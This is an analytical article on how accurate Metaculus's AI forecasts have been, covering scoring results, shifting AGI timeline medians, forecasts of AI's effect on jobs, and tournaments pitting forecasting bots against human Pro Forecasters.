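The results for 2025 are weak evidence about these later dates. Over three years, a forecaster can do well by extending a trend, but over thirty the answer depends much more on whether AGI arrives and what it does. Errors in a growth rate also compound. If the supercomputer record grew by 53% a year from 2022, it would reach about 77 exaflops in 2032. At the 18% a year seen up to 2025, it would reach about 6. By 2052, the first figure would be more than 2,000 times the second.

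The report also gives a 20% chance of a 1,000-exaflop machine by 2032 and a 75% chance of a million-exaflop machine by 2052. Its quotations show that both forecasts came from a single Pro, who warned that they "could easily end up being very wrong", although the report presents them as the forecasters' shared view.

Some of the questions may never get an answer. The Pros thought that by 2052 nearly every company of any size would use AI, and that "AI company" could mean almost anything. They expected the investment question to resolve as Ambiguous for both 2052 and 2122.

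## How accurate are Metaculus's AI forecasts, and what do they say now?

Metaculus's AI forecasts have been better than guessing, clearly on numerical questions and less clearly on yes-or-no ones. This record is weak evidence of how well its forecasters can predict the arrival of general AI. In the latest reading from 2026, they expected it around November 2030.

The main evidence on accuracy is *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (Metaculus, 30 May 2023), by staff members Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred. They scored all the resolved questions in the site's AI categories, 64 yes-or-no and 88 numerical.

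The Brier score works only for yes-or-no questions, so for the others they used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It treats a numerical forecast as a long series of yes-or-no forecasts (will the number be below 10, below 20 and so on) and averages their Brier scores. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | CRPS, 88 numerical questions |
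|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The baseline is a forecast of 50% on every yes-or-no question and, on numerical questions, a forecast that assigns equal probability to every value in the question's range.

### Was it "near chance"?

Metaculus was partly replying to a claim that its yes-or-no forecasts on AI were "near chance". The claim relied on a Brier score of 0.237, close to the 0.25 baseline. Metaculus answered that this score came from a small subset of the questions and that the score for all 64 was 0.207.

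It also argued that 0.207 could be a good score if the questions were hard. When an event has a 30% chance of happening, even a forecaster who knows this will score 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. Mühlbacher and his colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated Community Prediction, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. It still scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations.

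That point about difficulty is fair, but it doesn't refute the critics, because a forecaster can be well calibrated and still know nothing about individual questions. For example, if it rains on 30% of days in a town, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated.

The 50% baseline is also too easy to beat. According to Metaculus, about 70% of the yes-or-no questions in its main feed resolve as No. If the AI questions resolved No at the same rate, someone who entered 30% on each would have scored 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, almost as good as the Community Prediction. The Metaculus Prediction, at 0.182, would still have done better.

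So "near chance" was too harsh, but results on the 64 questions don't show that the crowd knew much more than that most things don't happen. The numerical results are more convincing. When the analysts repeatedly resampled the 88 numerical questions, the Community Prediction did as badly as the baseline in less than 0.1% of the resamples. The size of the gap still depends on the question writers, since a very wide range of allowed answers makes the baseline easier to beat.

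In the comments, one reader pointed out that Metaculus had an obvious conflict of interest in grading itself and asked for the data. Metaculus pointed to its public data interface and offered to share the code. It also acknowledged that the Community Prediction had been overconfident on the numerical AI questions where it did worst.

### Why short questions say little about distant ones

Every question in the analysis had resolved by May 2023, so none could test a forecast about 2040. Assuming that things will mostly stay as they are also helps forecasters on short-term questions. Metaculus tells its own forecasting bots to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That advice is sensible for forecasts about the next three months but could be badly wrong over the next thirty years.

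Many of the short questions were about things like chip exports, AI laws and companies' strategies. Mühlbacher and his colleagues wrote that forecasters who misunderstand something basic, such as access to hardware, will probably get the date of general AI wrong too. But understanding all the basics might not be enough to get it right.

More recent evidence suggests that AI is unusually hard to forecast, even over short periods. In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The general public and people with excellent records of forecasting geopolitics had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been only a little too optimistic.

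In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) gives an example from that summer. Top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics during 2026, and AI solved one within months. One miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, and Alexander reports that some experts don't think there is a problem with the forecasts. But the errors Todd describes are mostly in the same direction, which bad luck alone wouldn't usually cause.

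### When do forecasters expect general AI?

Metaculus has two long-running questions about when general AI will arrive, one about "weakly general" AI and a harder one, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Each requires a single system to pass four tests.

| Type of test | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions |
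| Knowledge and reasoning | At least 90% on a hard set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | At least 75% in every subject of a broad exam called MMLU, and 90% on average |
| Maths or programming | Beat 75% of students on SAT maths, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming test called APPS at the first attempt |
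| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions |

In a Turing test, judges try to tell a machine from a person through conversation. The system must also be unified enough to explain what it is doing, so four separate programs bundled together wouldn't pass.

In 2020, the median forecast for general AI was about 50 years away, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. On Metaculus, it had come down to January 2032 by December 2024 and to April 2030 two months later. It then moved back three years, to April 2033, in a reading that the reference site Longterm Wiki saved on 26 February 2026. Longterm Wiki recorded September 2032 on 15 March.

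The most recent forecast, from a list of questions on Metaculus, is 8 November 2030. The list showed that date on 26 October 2026, but it had shown identical figures on 26 July, so the forecast may be from the summer.

| Date of reading | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | July 2027 | January 2032 | April 2043 | 1,437 |
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 | 1,499 |
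| 26 February 2026 | 2029 | April 2033 | – | about 1,800 |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | – | about 1,800 |
| 26 July to 26 October 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 | about 1,900 |

The median has moved by two or three years at a time, sometimes within months, so the exact date isn't very useful. The range is more informative. Even in the latest reading, forecasters gave a 25% chance that general AI would arrive after October 2036.

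In 2023, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was January 2026, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. A year earlier, it was October 2042. By December 2024 the median had moved to December 2026, and the latest is 3 September 2027. The middle half of forecasts now runs from September 2026 to November 2029, and the question has about 1,800 forecasters.

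So the 2023 forecast was too early, even though most people were underestimating AI at the time. The question's wording probably explains much of this, because a system could be far more capable than the writers had in mind and still not count. The Loebner Prize no longer runs, and AI companies have little reason to spend money on an old video game. Most large models have probably also seen more than ten SAT exams in training, which would disqualify them however good they are at maths.

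### Is that what people mean by general intelligence?

80,000 Hours argues that Metaculus's definition of general AI is both too strict and too loose. The definition requires robotics, which lags behind other abilities, so an AI that could do every office job would still fail if it couldn't build a model car, which is one of the four tests. But the definition doesn't test whether a system can work on its own for weeks or have original scientific ideas, so an AI could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

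According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean-language article on whether anyone can score such forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute used a definition more closely tied to work. It asked its panel of experts and top forecasters about AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median forecast in spring 2026 was 2050, about 20 years later than Metaculus's.

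The definition can't explain the whole gap, because different people answered. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts forecasters who are unusually interested in AI. In 2022, a group of 33 people with strong records of forecasting politics used the same definition as Metaculus and gave only a 25% chance of general AI by 2048, although that was before ChatGPT.

Metaculus's own forecasts don't fit together well either. On another question in the same list, 357 people expected superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, that would be January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians from different groups don't have to add up, and the robotics test may explain some of the delay, but it still makes sense to consider both dates when planning.

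The list also includes a 1% chance, from 168 forecasters, that humans will be extinct five years after general AI arrives. This is poor evidence that the danger is small, because someone who correctly predicts extinction will never receive the points, so forecasters have no scoring incentive to take that outcome seriously.

### What about jobs?

In 2026 Metaculus launched a tournament on how AI will affect American jobs by 2035. Anyone can enter, and five Pro Forecasters also take part. Metaculus's *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* displays the results and updates them continuously.

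In the first round, forecasters expected total US employment to fall by about 3% between 2025 and 2035. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the government agency that tracks employment, projected growth of about 3% over a decade. Forecasters expected the most exposed occupations to shrink by 17.2%. By 5 December 2026, the statistics page of Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* showed milder forecasts:

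| Forecast for 2035 | First round | 5 December 2026 | Forecasters in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total US employment, change from 2025 | about −3% | −2.24% | 61 |
| Software developers | – | −10.41% | 61 |
| Financial specialists | – | −9.66% | 48 |
| Services sales representatives | – | −8.79% | 45 |
| Average of those three occupations | −17.2% | −9.6% | – |
| Average working week | 34 hours | 36.5 hours | 47 |
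| Unemployment among new graduates | 12% | 10.5% | 54 |

"Most exposed" is a slightly misleading name for the three occupations, because Metaculus picks the three with the worst forecasts out of 15, not the three where AI can do the most work. A group chosen this way would look bad almost by definition. But the same three were at the bottom in both rounds, so the change from 17.2% to 9.6% reflects a real change in forecasters' views. Forecasters also changed their minds about restaurant servers and schoolteachers, whose numbers they first expected to grow and now expect to fall slightly.

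The range around the median is wide. Forecasters gave a 25% chance that total employment would fall by more than 11.34%, and a 25% chance that it would grow by more than 4.54%. Pro Forecaster Ľuboš Saloky expected a fall of roughly 11% after counting people who give up looking for work. Another Pro Forecaster, Patrick Molgaard, thought jobs might disappear more slowly than the technology would allow. He pointed out that the number of photo processing workers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, even though their technology was already largely obsolete.

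Metaculus treats the Bureau's projection of 3% growth as a rough picture of a future with little AI, which would make AI responsible for about five percentage points of the gap between that projection and the expected decline. But Metaculus also asked what would happen if AI stopped improving, and 48 forecasters expected growth of only 0.69%. By that measure, further progress in AI accounts for about three points. The rest could come from companies adopting existing AI, or from forecasters being more pessimistic than the Bureau.

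These forecasts conflict with the ones about general AI. A 50% chance of general AI by November 2030 means a 50% chance that it will have existed for at least five years by November 2035. On a separate Metaculus question, the median forecast from 28 people was that only 39.7% of Americans would have jobs five years after general AI arrives, compared with about 60% in recent years. Together, these medians suggest roughly a 25% chance that employment will fall by a third or more by late 2035. Forecasters in the jobs tournament give a 25% chance of a fall of just 11% or more. People who answer questions about general AI may expect more from it than the people who forecast jobs.

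### Bots and human forecasters

Metaculus also runs tournaments in which AI bots forecast against one another and against Pro Forecasters. In the newest results, published on 1 December 2026, a team of ten Pros narrowly beat a team of the ten best bots, by 0.26 points per question, which is far too little to rule out luck (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

The points compare the probabilities the two teams gave the right answer. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots were 20.03 points behind, which is like giving the right answer a probability of 57% when the Pros gave it 70%. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the gap was down to 1.25 points by spring 2026. Individual Pros still took the top four places that summer, and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

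The comparison with the Community Prediction is less direct. In May 2026, general-purpose models without special forecasting software were approaching the Community Prediction's accuracy on Metaculus's leaderboard, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Specialised bots do better. On 20 August they held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup, including first, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these bots, but says such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict tests.

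This is awkward for Metaculus, a platform built on human judgement. Alexander paid $8 for a bot's forecast that took five minutes, whereas hiring a team of top human forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Human forecasters already use AI for research, so the Community Prediction is becoming less of a purely human benchmark. Metaculus may end up more valuable for writing good questions and settling them fairly, which is just as necessary when bots make the forecasts.

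But bots haven't yet solved the problems that matter most for AI forecasts. The tournaments use questions that resolve within months, and Alexander reports that bots, like people, have underestimated AI progress. About a year before his November 2026 post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what will happen to employment if AI stops improving. The experts Alexander spoke to thought bots still trailed the best human forecasters on such questions.
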